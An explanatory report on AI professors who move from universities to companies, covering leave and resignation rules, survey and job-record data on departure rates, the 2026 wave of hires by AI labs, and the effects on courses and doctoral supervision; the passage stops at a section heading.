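# AI professors who move to private companies, and what happens to university teaching and doctoral training

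## What does an AI professor do for students, and what counts as leaving?

Artificial intelligence developed largely in university computer science departments, and since about 2013 technology companies have been hiring the professors who work on it. In 2013, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto began dividing his time between the university and Google, and Yann LeCun of New York University agreed to run a new AI laboratory at Facebook while keeping his university post. Many more professors have since joined companies, and some have founded their own. Several studies call the net loss of researchers from universities to companies a *brain drain*. Besides doing research, these people teach courses and train doctoral students, and both universities and companies hire from among these students.

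In this report, a *departure* is a professor's move to a company or startup. It is full if the professor gives up the university post and partial if the professor keeps some of it. What students lose depends on which of the professor's duties stop, and for how long. Practice varies by country. The North American system is unusually well documented because the Computing Research Association (CRA), an association of computing departments and laboratories, has surveyed doctorate-granting departments every year since 1974.

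### The duties of a professor

In its definitions for departments, CRA (2025) puts research at 40% to 60% of a professor's time, teaching at 20% to 40%, and service at 10% to 20%.

Teaching means lecture courses, mostly for undergraduates, and graduate seminars, which are smaller and often cover recent papers in the professor's own speciality. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) found a median load of three semester courses a year for professors in the US and Canada, and two at private American computer science departments. Many professors can teach less. Departments often reduce the load for new recruits and for colleagues with administrative jobs, and a professor with grant money can often *buy out* of a course, which means that the grant pays part of the professor's salary and the university uses the savings to pay someone else to teach.

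A senior professor's research consists largely of running a group. The professor applies for grants, mostly from government agencies, and spends them on equipment, computing time and people. The professor is also the *adviser* of several doctoral students, supervising their research and often paying for it. An adviser helps each student choose a problem, meets them regularly, criticises drafts and later writes the recommendation letters on which a first job may depend.

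Service covers the work that keeps a department running. Professors vote on hiring, decide which doctoral students to admit, and sit on the committees that examine other professors' students.

### The stages of a doctorate

Stanford University's *Doctor of Philosophy*, the official description of its computer science doctorate, gives the programme's length as six years. Students work with one to three professors in turn during their first year and should have a permanent adviser by the end of it. Courses take up much of the second and third years. Students should become candidates for the degree by the end of the second year, which requires having taken a graduate course with each of four regular faculty members.

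By the spring of the third year, the student should pass a qualifying examination in the area of the planned dissertation. A student may take it twice, and a second failure is by default a cause for dismissal. Within a year of passing, the student forms a reading committee of the adviser and at least two other readers, and presents a thesis proposal to it by the spring of the fourth year. The student spends the remaining time on research, writing and a final oral examination.

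Throughout the doctorate, the adviser judges whether the student is making satisfactory progress. Stanford University lets students change advisers but does not want them to go for long without one after the first year. Changing advisers becomes harder as time passes, because a first-year student has not yet chosen one, while a student in year five has an approved proposal, a committee and probably several half-finished papers in a speciality that the adviser knows and another professor may not.

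### Who pays for a doctoral student

Few doctoral students in computing pay their own way. Their support normally takes one of these forms:

- A *research assistantship* is pay for work on a professor's project, usually for at least 20 hours a week.
- A *teaching assistantship* is pay for helping to teach undergraduates, for about the same hours.
- A *fellowship* is an award that supports the student without tying the money to a project or a class.

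*Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, covers 2,217 people who earned US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Of these, 57.7% named a research assistantship or something similar as their main support, 15.9% a teaching assistantship, 14.9% a fellowship or other grant, and 7.5% their own resources.

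CRA's *Graduate Support* reports a much larger role for teaching. About 41% of the students that departments were supporting in 2025 were teaching assistants. The two sets of figures are probably compatible. A student who teaches for two years and is then funded by a grant for four will name the grant as the main source of support, but will appear as a teaching assistant in two of the six yearly counts.

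When an adviser leaves, the risk to a student's pay depends mainly on who funds it. CRA found that American universities paid for 99% of teaching assistants in the departments it surveyed out of their own funds, but only 40% of research assistants. Outside money, mostly grants, supported the other research assistants. A teaching assistant's pay therefore does not depend on the adviser, while a research assistant's often depends on a grant that the adviser won and still directs. A department can move a research assistant who loses funding onto teaching with almost no loss of income, since the median nine-month stipend is about $27,400 for research assistants and $26,500 for teaching assistants. But the student loses time on the dissertation, because marking homework does not contribute to it the way work on the adviser's project often does.

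### Who may supervise

Job titles are a poor guide to who does what. When the CRA asked departments in 2016 what they called their full-time teaching staff, Bizot and Zweben, in *The CRA Taulbee Survey and Teaching Faculty Data*, found that half of the 120 that answered used a title with the word "professor" in it, such as "professor of the practice". The usual arrangements are these:

| Post | Contract | Median semester courses a year | Supervises doctorates? |
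|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | Permanent | 3 | Yes |
| Untenured professor | Probation, usually five to nine years, then a tenure review | 3 | Yes |
| Teaching-track lecturer | Three to five years, renewable | 6 | Usually not, though many advise undergraduate researchers |
| Research professor or scientist | Typically one year, renewable, often on grant money | Few or none | Varies |
| Adjunct | Part-time, often by the course | Varies | Rarely as the main adviser |

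A professor who resigns to join a company may keep an adjunct title. *Reading Committee*, a copy of Stanford's rules for computer science, requires a student's principal adviser to belong to the Academic Council, the body of the university's regular faculty. Every committee also needs two computer science professors, and adjuncts do not count towards the two. A former professor with an adjunct title could therefore keep giving a seminar at Stanford but could not remain a student's principal adviser.

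### The ways of leaving

*Consulting* is the loosest tie to a company and does not count as leaving. The professor sells advice, commonly for up to a day a week, and keeps the same courses, students and salary. Consulting is very common. In *The Future of Computing Research*, Boules, Douglas and colleagues (2016) surveyed academics and people in industry. Half of the respondents reported paid consulting arrangements, though the authors acknowledged that their sample might be biased.

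A professor who takes a *part-time company post* leaves only partly, holding both jobs at once in an arrangement known as *dual affiliation*. The university normally cuts pay and teaching in proportion, while the students stay with their adviser and get whatever time is left. The professor still occupies the *salary line*, the permanent place in the department's budget. The department saves a fraction of a salary, which is enough to pay someone to teach a course or two but not to hire another professor. Boules and colleagues noted in 2016 that part-time leave was often hard to arrange or against the rules.

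A professor who *founds a firm while in post* may still draw the full salary, teach the same courses (perhaps buying out of one) and advise the same students, doing the firm's work in the time the university allows for outside activity. Any loss to students is a loss of the professor's attention, which no survey of posts can detect. If the students also work for the firm, there is a further complication, because their adviser is also their employer.

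A professor on a *leave of absence* is away from campus for a fixed period, usually without university pay, and has the right to come back. The University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025) lists "innovation and entrepreneurship activities" among the accepted grounds. The university grants this leave for up to a year at a time and may renew it, but not indefinitely. Normally, only professors with tenure or its equivalent get more than one year. Professors on leave remain employees and must follow the same rules on outside work and intellectual property as before.

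Other universities set firmer limits. At the University of Michigan, the governing board must approve unpaid leave of more than a year, and an extension past two years is "virtually impossible". According to Stanford Medicine, Stanford's university-wide limit for staff on nine-month appointments is six quarters, or two academic years, in any seven years.

During the leave, someone else has to teach the professor's courses. The University of California requires a department to tell any temporary replacement in writing that the job ends with the leave. The absent professor's unspent salary can pay for that replacement, but the position stays reserved, so the department cannot hire a permanent successor. Arrangements for students are less settled, and some keep the same adviser remotely while others move to a new one. The University of Wisconsin–Madison expects the professor and the department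 to work out a plan that meets the students' needs.

*Resignation* is the full departure. The professor's courses need a permanent new teacher, and the students need a new adviser unless the company recruits them too. Boules and colleagues described firms that recruited entire research groups. The salary line becomes free, and the department can ask the university for permission to refill it. Resignation may be reversible for a while. At UW-Madison, a tenured professor can return within two years without a new tenure review if a position is open, the department supports the request and the dean agrees.

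Any count of departures depends on which arrangements in this range count as leaving. The CRA asks departments each year why they lost faculty, and its list of reasons includes taking a non-academic job and switching to part-time work but has no separate category for leave. A professor in the second year of leave at a company may therefore still be counted as a member of the department, despite not having taught since the leave began.

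### A worked example

In a hypothetical department, 20 AI professors each teach two courses a year and advise six doctoral students, for a total of 40 courses and 120 students. If three of the professors go on leave to companies, the department needs other teachers for six courses and other advisers for 18 students, which is 15% of each.

The problems are very different even though the percentages are equal. The median teaching-track lecturer teaches six courses a year, so one temporary appointment could fill the teaching gap, depending on the courses. An introduction to machine learning has a syllabus, old problem sets and several people in the department who could teach it next term. A seminar on the absent professor's own research has none of these, so the department will most likely drop it for the year. Departments may also have little spare teaching capacity. Siek and Batten reported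 that the number of professors was growing at about a tenth of the rate of undergraduate enrolment, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that universities had already begun to restrict access to computer science courses.

Changing advisers is harder for students who are further along. Dividing the 18 students among the 17 remaining professors adds only about one to each group. But if the students are spread evenly over a six-year programme, three are in their first year and can simply choose someone else, while six are in their last two years and have approved proposals. Those six would have to either work with a supervisor who does not know their subject or change subjects.

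Funding is a further constraint. If the 18 students match the averages in the CRA's count, about nine are research assistants, and five or six of those are paid from outside funds. These five or six can continue if the absent professor keeps directing the grant or a colleague takes it over. Otherwise the department can offer them teaching work, usually from the next term.

Doctoral committees also lose readers. Suppose the 60 students in years four to six each have two readers besides their adviser, all drawn from the same 20 professors. That makes 120 places, or six per professor, so the three absences leave 18 empty. Colleagues can fill these within a term, but they will have more to read.

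So a department can find someone within a term to give a standard lecture course, read a thesis or sign a form, but not to teach a specialist seminar, take over from an adviser who has followed a dissertation for four years, or bring in grants and new students. That work needs another professor, and a leave can be worse for the department than a resignation because the position stays reserved. If the three decide after two years not to return, the search for replacements starts only then and may well take a year.

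The search for a replacement may also fail. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departments filled 78% of the assistant professor posts they tried to fill in 2025, 57% of the associate professor posts and 72% of the full professor posts. Searches failed most often because candidates turned the offer down. Even a search that succeeds at the first attempt would leave a gap of about three years, or half the length of a doctorate, and the new professor would quite possibly start with a reduced teaching load.

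## How many AI professors leave, why, and do they come back?

Nobody keeps a full record of how many AI professors leave or how many return. The best data cover a much wider group than professors and end in 2021. The evidence for 2026 is mostly journalists' lists of names.

### The early departures

In 2013, Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a startup built out of his Toronto laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*). A year earlier, the three had built AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest by a large margin. After the move, Hinton became an emeritus professor at Toronto.

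Other early moves, like LeCun's, were less final. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business. Some professors have left to start companies. Akcigit and colleagues mention one they know, Douglas Hanley, who gave up a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to found an AI startup.

In 2015 the ride-hailing company Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre to build self-driving cars. The episode became a standard example of the brain drain, but most of those hired were engineers and other research staff, and very few were professors.

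Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted the AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, a study of student startups published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. They found that 16 left Carnegie Mellon, and about a dozen each left the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Washington. These counts are approximate, since they differ between versions of the paper. Carnegie Mellon has one of the largest AI faculties in the world and lost about one professor a year, which is slow enough that a department of its size could probably replace them if its searches succeeded.

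### What US job records show

Most studies of the brain drain track researchers through their publications. But people who join companies publish less, so they drop out of the data soon after they move. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by linking publications to US Census Bureau job records.

The researchers began with Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers that lists each author's name and institution. For each author, they searched Census Bureau files for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution. They also matched the institution to the bureau's register of employers. Finally, they searched job records for one of those people working for a matched employer within two years of the paper's publication. The job records come from state unemployment insurance and cover more than 95% of private-sector employment, with earnings for every quarter. This procedure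 matched 63% of all paper-author pairs.

The resulting history covers 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. An AI researcher here is someone who has published more papers in AI than in any other field. The definition of AI includes machine learning, computer vision, language processing, data science and mathematical optimisation.

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The number of AI researchers at universities also grew over the two decades, from about 3,800 to 12,000, but the number in industry grew faster, from about 3,500 to 22,500. Most of industry's growth did not come from hiring people away from universities. The study's totals imply that only about 6,500 of the 42,000 people appear in both sectors over the period, and some of those moved from industry to a university.

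The more relevant number is the *transition rate*, the share of university researchers who move to a job outside universities within a year. It rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. If the annual rate stayed at 2.2%, about 10.5% of researchers would leave within five years (1 − 0.978⁵). At 3.4%, about 16% would.

This calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, but researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones.

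| Researchers at universities | Leaving per year, about 2010 | Within five years | Leaving per year, 2021 | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | 10.5% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Under 40 | 4.4% | 20% | 6.6% | 29% |
| 40 and over | 0.8% | 4% | 1.1% | 5% |

None of these figures is a rate of faculty departure. The study counts people as researchers once they publish a first paper, so the data include postdocs and many doctoral students, whose assistantships put them on the university payroll. A new graduate with two papers who takes a first job at Google counts as moving from academia to industry, even though no department has lost a teacher, no student has lost an adviser, and doctoral programmes exist partly to prepare people for such jobs.

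Junior researchers seem to make up much of the movement to industry. The average AI researcher at a university earned only $87,000 in 2021, not adjusted for inflation, and Akcigit and colleagues think the growing number of doctoral students and adjuncts in the data held the average down. Their comparison of people who changed jobs is stronger evidence. Two years before moving, those who went to industry typically earned about $57,000 a year in 2015 dollars, which looks more like a postdoc's salary than a professor's. Those who went to another university typically earned about $90,000.

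The rate for people aged 40 and over is probably the best available estimate for senior professors, since few doctoral students are that old. It is still rough, because it leaves out professors in their thirties, who may well be the most mobile. "Industry" in this study also means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, which hired a noticeable share of the leavers over 45.

In the hypothetical department of 20 AI professors, a rate of 1.1% would mean one departure every four or five years, and 3.4% would mean about two every three years. At either rate, a department that loses three at once has either been very unlucky or has something companies particularly want. Both rates are averages across all American universities, so they do not describe Stanford or Berkeley.

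The other limit is that the data stop in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't cover the hiring that followed. They may also give a misleading picture of where people go. After 2017, moves by under-40s into *incumbents*, which the study defines as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while moves to all other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that favors firms with a lot of data and computing power. That is plausible, but Google, founded in 1998, only became old enough to count as an incumbent in 2018, which may explain some of the rise. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have done much of the recent hiring, are too young to count as incumbents.

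### What happens to their research

Akcigit and colleagues used the same data to study what researchers produce after they move. They compared people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison removes some of the difference between people who move and people who stay.

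Three years later, those in industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, and their output of papers had fallen by about 64% relative to the other group. Their patents had risen by 530%, a large percentage because they had averaged only 0.06 patents a year before the move, compared with about two papers. On average, leavers published at least one fewer paper a year and gained about one patent every three years.

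Papers are an imperfect measure of research because a company can do excellent work and keep it secret, but graduate seminars can't use secret work. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, in *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), found that the papers researchers publish after moving to companies are also less novel than their earlier ones.

These results cover only people who worked outside universities for at least three years after the year they moved, so the study does not measure the output of professors who spend one year at a company and return.

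### Are young stars 100 times likelier to leave?

Young, highly cited AI researchers are 100 times more likely than others to leave for industry, according to a statistic that has circulated widely in 2026. It comes from *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, a *Nature* essay in which the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that extreme salaries are distorting the careers of scientists in general.

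In the essay's other version, *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future of science*, the 100-fold difference refers only to the chance of moving in the following year, and only to early-career researchers with top citation counts compared with ten-year veterans with average citation counts. Researchers estimated it with a statistical model fitted to data from nearly seven million papers. The 2025 analysis appears to be the one by Jurowetzki and colleagues.

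The 100-fold ratio compares young, highly cited researchers with average veterans, so it reflects differences in both career stage and citations. For age alone, the Census data give a ratio of about six. A ratio also doesn't show how many people leave. If the average veteran had a 0.05% chance of moving in a given year, a young star would have a 5% chance, and 95 out of 100 young stars would still be at their universities a year later.

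I would not dismiss the statistic, though.

It concerns the people departments most want to hire as assistant professors, and losing them leaves departments with fewer advisers years later.

### The departures of 2026

*The Atlantic* has reportedly counted at least 22 professors who left for AI companies in 2026. The technology publication *The Information* published its own list in July, which 张 summarised for Chinese readers in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told *The Information* that faculty departures had risen sharply this year and that the effects were far more serious than most people realised.

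The table lists ten of the best-documented cases and separates professors on leave from those who have resigned. Headlines about an exodus tend to omit this distinction.

| Professor | Field and university | Company | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad Jones | Economics, Stanford | Anthropic | Leave |
| Anton Korinek | Economics, Virginia | Anthropic | Leave |
| Alexander Imas | Economics, Chicago | Google | Leave |
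| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematics, Toronto | OpenAI | Leave |
| Rahul Jain | AI, Southern California | Google DeepMind | Leave |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy, Illinois | Anthropic | Leave, then resignation |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Computer science, Stanford | Meta | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Computer science, Illinois | Meta | Unclear |
| Jelani Nelson | Computer science, Berkeley | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Physics | Anthropic | Unclear |

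Five of the six whose terms are known were still on leave when last reported, so their departments cannot yet hire permanent successors.

The computer scientists matter most for the training of AI students. Nelson headed Berkeley's computer science division, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, so Berkeley lost an administrator as well as a teacher. Koyejo had been supervising a Stanford doctoral student who developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. When Koyejo joined Meta in July, it was unclear whether the move meant full leave or some continued teaching. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, worries about the effect of such moves on open AI models in the West, because the hiring companies mostly keep their models closed.

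The professors leaving in 2026 come from a wider range of subjects than before. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Tsimerman announced the move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Google and Anthropic hired the three economists in the table within about three months to study how AI affects jobs and growth. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is also on leave, from Duke University. Jones and Andrew Hall are both away from Stanford's business school this year, and its dean, Sarah Soule, worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026).

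Philosophy has had fewer departures. When Levinstein's resignation became known, *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asked whether any tenured philosopher had left for an AI company before. Readers suggested two possible precedents: Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university in about 2014, and Lisa Miracchi Titus, who gave up a tenured post at the University of Denver for Meta.

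Universities are also hiring philosophers of AI. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, describes soaring demand for them in an otherwise bleak humanities job market. Philosophy departments could therefore lose several well-known people to companies and still teach more about AI than before. No comparable relief is in sight for computer science departments, which already struggle to fill the senior posts they advertise.

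Lists like these cannot show the rate at which professors leave. Reporters notice professors who are famous or who announce their moves, and an assistant professor who quietly resigns from a less prominent university will probably not appear. The lists also mix disciplines and countries, and they count a one-year leave the same as a resignation. Comparing the 22 departures in 2026 with Gofman and Jin's earlier counts therefore cannot show how much departures have increased. Gonzalez's impression of a sharp rise is credible, but it comes from one of the universities most exposed to the labs.

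### Why they leave

#### Pay

The pay gap is the best-measured of the possible causes. In 2001, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year, and the top 1% at universities earned $301,000. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because Akcigit and colleagues could see income from exercised stock options but not the value of options people still held.

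Few professors are in the top 1% of earners, but the pattern is similar for the top 10%. The threshold for that group more than doubled in industry, from about $236,000 to $517,000, but barely rose at universities, from $184,000 to $186,000. Researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than comparable people who changed universities. For scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%.

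The figures in the news are far larger but less relevant. Sanders and Schneier cite a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years, but it went to a startup co-founder, not a professor. Stock matters more for ordinary recruits. Soule named the prospect of lucrative share listings as one of the attractions of the leading labs, and universities cannot offer stock.

#### Compute and data

Professors talk more about *compute*, the processors and running time needed to train and test AI models. Gonzalez said that with access to industry's resources, it would be very hard to go back to a university and do research with graduate students who have very little equipment. Raising professors' salaries would not fix this lack of equipment.

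The timing does not show whether professors left for higher pay or for more computing power, because top industry salaries and investment in computing both took off in the early 2010s. In 2011 Google set up a research group, Google Brain, that trained neural networks on about 16,000 processors. Companies bought machines and hired researchers together because each made the other more productive, so a researcher who accepted an offer got both the salary and the computing power. Akcigit and colleagues write only that the changes "coincided", and they did not measure anyone's access to compute.

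Most of the economists and philosophers do not need to train large models, so compute can hardly be the main reason for their moves. At a lab, economists can get private data on how hundreds of millions of people use AI, though how useful this data is remains disputed. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time before leaving in May, told Tiku that usage data will not reveal whether an outsourced worker is about to be replaced. Mishkin argued that researchers would have to watch a company redesign its workflow to learn that.

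#### A sense of mission

Some professors think AI is the most important thing happening in the world and want to influence it from inside. Tsimerman chose a safety team when almost any mathematics department would have made him an offer, which fits this explanation better than most.

新智元 reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned internally that more and more people were joining the company for the money and not for the mission. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reported the same concern. Amodei was speaking of new staff in general, few of whom are professors, but his warning is more believable because it is awkward for an employer to admit.

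Some academics have ruled out joining a company. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote in May that he would never work for a large technology company. He said a friend on Capitol Hill had inspired the promise by claiming that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some tie to industry. Casper does not claim to be typical, and he told Tiku that most people on one floor at MIT have a possible future at Anthropic in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

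Professors who leave can also lose the freedom to publish, which salary comparisons omit. Brad Carson, a former university president who now chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. That is a serious loss for scholars whose reputations rest on publishing freely. Many accept it anyway, which suggests that the attractions of leaving are strong.

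#### Cuts to research funding

Of the possible reasons professors leave, cuts to government research funding have the least evidence behind them. Casper mentioned uncertainty over federal science funding, but as a reason for being willing to take AI companies' money indirectly while staying at a university.

Funding cuts also cannot explain the long rise in departures, which was well under way in the 2010s, but they could be adding to the 2026 wave. A professor whose grant ends keeps a salary but may lose the money for students and computing time, and then has less to give up by leaving. No available data show how many people have left for this reason.

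On this evidence, the most likely explanation for computer scientists leaving is pay and compute together. Since every large lab offers both, it may be a mistake to ask which matters more. For economists, data and influence over policy probably matter more than compute. Asking those who left would help, although people whose income has just multiplied may not report their motives accurately.

### Do they come back?

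Some professors come back, as Fei-Fei Li did when she returned to Stanford from Google in 2018. Ideally, Gonzalez said, professors go to industry, learn how the most advanced systems are built, and bring that knowledge back to their students. If most of the professors now on leave do this, the 2026 wave of departures could improve what universities teach.

According to 张, Gonzalez predicts that most colleagues who have used academic leave to join AI labs will stay in industry. Levinstein took leave from Illinois to work at Anthropic and then left the university permanently.

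The only large-scale figure comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left universities were still in industry five years later. At most 30% had returned to universities, and the share may be lower because people who move abroad or work for themselves can also disappear from the job records.

This number doesn't apply directly to professors on leave, because many of the people it counts were new graduates or postdocs who would have had to compete for a university post. Tenured professors on leave already have a post to go back to, so they would probably return at a higher rate. But the people in the data left before 2022, when companies' advantage over universities in computing power and top pay was smaller, so professors who leave now may have less reason to return. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, though Gonzalez's guess is informed by knowing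 the people involved.

Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, many of the big corporate labs let established academics keep a university appointment and continue training graduate students. Academics in these part-time posts do not have to choose between a university and a company. Professors disagree about whether such posts have become rarer.

Professors on full leave will eventually have to decide whether to return. Stanford limits leave to two academic years, so a professor who left in the summer of 2026 must decide by the summer of 2028, and some universities will want an answer sooner. Until then, neither the department nor the students can know whether the adviser will come back.

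## What happens to courses when AI professors leave?

Universities plan their timetables months ahead, so when a professor leaves in the summer, students may have already chosen a course that the professor was due to teach. In January 2025, Brown University's computer science department emailed students about course cancellations for the next academic year. It planned to settle the list by April, when students would register for the autumn, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *CS Department announces course cancellations, changes for next academic year* (2025). Koyejo and Li joined Meta in July. A department with a calendar like Brown's that lost a professor then would have only the summer holidays to find another teacher.

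### How a department covers a course

The cheapest choice is to cancel the course. A department can do this fairly easily with an elective, but not with a course that the degree requires or that later courses build on. Even if the course is cancelled for only one year, students about to enter their final year will never get to take it.

The department can also send the students to a similar course, which then needs a larger room and more teaching assistants. Many departments have already reached their limit. CSET cites a 2018 survey in which 62% of doctorate-granting departments were limiting enrolment in popular computing courses or considering it.

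Otherwise, somebody else has to teach the course:

| Substitute | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another professor | Anything close to the professor's own research | Usually has to drop another course |
| Teaching-track lecturer | Introductory and core courses | Already has a heavy load |
| Adjunct | A single course, often a practical one | May not be available next year |
| Doctoral student | A course the student has already assisted with | Loses time on the dissertation |
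| Company researcher | Current industrial practice | Needs an employer's consent and a campus nearby |

Another professor is often the best substitute, but the department still has one fewer person to teach its courses. Whoever takes over machine learning will probably stop teaching something else, and the department may cancel a course that had nothing to do with the professor who left.

Students may learn as much from a substitute. CSET found conflicting research on whether tenure-track professors teach better than other staff.

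The professor who left may also have been teaching very little. CSET notes that professors with large grants can sometimes buy out of undergraduate and master's teaching for years while still supervising doctoral students. In Chief Learning Officer's *How Brain Drain from Academia Could Impact the AI Talent Pool*, Andrew Chamberlain, then chief economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, was similarly unworried because, he argued, the researchers companies hire aren't always the people who teach. His argument is fair for large undergraduate courses but much weaker for graduate seminars, which active researchers usually teach.

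### Why seminars are harder to cover than lecture courses

In the hypothetical department of 20 AI professors, an introduction to machine learning was easy to reassign, unlike a specialist seminar. Anyone with a recent doctorate in the field knows its standard topics, such as regression and gradient descent, and may well have helped teach them. At UC Davis, a lecturer and two teaching-track professors helped design a broad new introduction to AI.

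A seminar on current research has no settled content. The professor might pick 20 papers from the past year or two, and students come to learn which are wrong, which matter and what nobody has tried yet. In AI, last year's reading list is already out of date, so a substitute who reused it would not be teaching current research.

Seminars are also easier to cancel than large courses, because a seminar might have 12 students rather than 300, and cancelling it doesn't keep them from taking later courses. In the 2018 survey, 61% of departments reported cutting small courses, though this figure may include some that were only considering it. The loss can still be serious for new doctoral students, who may rely on seminars to find a research topic and get to know a possible adviser.

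Even a popular course on a standard subject is at risk if it depends on one person. Brown cancelled Operating Systems for 2025–26 although 109 students were taking it at the time. Tom Doeppner, the department's vice chair, had typically taught it every spring and was not going to teach the following year.

### Courses that universities have lost

Each case here lacks at least one of three details: the name of the professor, the company that hired them, and a course that disappeared as a result.

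The closest example of absences affecting a timetable is at Brown, where the department cancelled 13 courses for 2025–26 or listed them as at risk. Kathi Fisler, who co-directs the undergraduate programme, said the changes were not unusual and attributed them partly to professors being on "sabbatical or other forms of leave". One student had hoped to take Computational Linguistics, which the department dropped because of a sabbatical, and Data Science, which it discontinued. Brown also ended an introductory course that had attracted only eight students, and it announced two new courses.

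*The Brown Daily Herald* did not link any of this to a company, but the case shows that a department can lose a dozen courses in what it considers a normal year. A list of courses cancelled after a professor joined OpenAI would therefore prove little without knowing how many the department normally cancels.

Harvard has lost professors to companies, but the effect on their courses is unclear. The Harvard Crimson's *'Hyped Just About Right'* reported that Yaron Singer left to focus on Robust Intelligence, an AI security startup, and that Boaz Barak took leave to work at OpenAI.

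When a professor leaves, the courses closest to that professor's own research are most at risk. Jelani Nelson, who joined Anthropic from Berkeley, had earlier moved to Berkeley from Harvard. At Harvard, Nelson had taught Advanced Algorithms and Sketching Algorithms for Big Data, according to The Harvard Crimson. Many theoretical computer scientists could teach the first course, but the second was close to Nelson's research on very large datasets. It makes little difference to the students left behind whether a professor goes to a company or to another university. It does matter for students in general, because a professor who changes universities can teach the same seminar at the new one.

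Universities also drop courses when no professor has left. In autumn 2025, Yale stopped offering its version of CS50, the introductory computer science course it taught jointly with Harvard. Yale Daily News reported that the reason was money and that the computer science faculty was growing at the time.

### When people from companies teach

Gonzalez reasonably hopes that professors will return from industry and teach what they learned there, but there are few good examples of this. There is more evidence about practitioners who come to campus to teach.

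The most visible example is Stanford's CS 153, taught by Anjney Midha, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Abbott, a former Apple vice president. Its guests include the chief executives of OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *At 'AI Coachella,' Stanford Students Line Up to Learn*. The course was in its fourth year, and its 500 seats filled quickly. A lecturer, Mihail Eric, teaches another popular Stanford course, on writing software with AI tools, according to Briefly's *The hottest Stanford computer science class isn't banning AI tools*.

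Full classes show that students want such courses, but not that they learn more in them. Some students presumably also come for the contacts. A course on how companies build AI does not replace a seminar in which doctoral students critique recent papers, although it may well be more useful to an undergraduate looking for a job.

Few other universities could copy CS 153, because few have so many technology executives nearby. A more modest arrangement is possible elsewhere. Next IT, a software company in Spokane Valley, Washington, had one of its lead researchers teach university courses. Daniel Tauritz, a computer scientist at Missouri S&T, suggested that companies lend staff to teach while a professor is on sabbatical. Lent staff could also cover for a professor on leave at a company, if an outsider could take over the course.

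### Did company hiring cause the shortage of teachers?

In a 2022 study for CSET, Remco Zwetsloot and Jack Corrigan found little evidence that company hiring is to blame for overcrowded AI courses. Their study is the main challenge to this common explanation.

They used computer science as a stand-in for AI, because they knew of no national register of AI courses or of the people who teach them. Most of their data came from the CRA's annual survey of American departments:

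| | 2011 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60,661 | 182,262 | +200% |
| Tenure-track professors | 3,455 | 4,390 | +27% |
| Teaching-track staff | 521 | 1,564 | +200% |
| All faculty, including researchers | 4,363 | 6,230 | +43% |
| Students per faculty member | 14 | 29 | About double |

Teaching-track staff grew by about the same percentage as enrolment, but departments gained only about 1,000 of these teachers for about 118,000 more bachelor's and master's students. In the 2018 survey, more than 90% of departments said they had too few faculty. Small colleges without doctoral students to help with teaching had particular trouble. Swarthmore College introduced a lottery for places in computer science courses and cut the number of courses its major required from nine to eight.

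Zwetsloot and Corrigan said that these figures do not prove a shortage of teachers, since nobody had measured how many students wanted a course and failed to get in. But they thought a shortage was likely, and asked what had caused it.

#### The case against blaming companies

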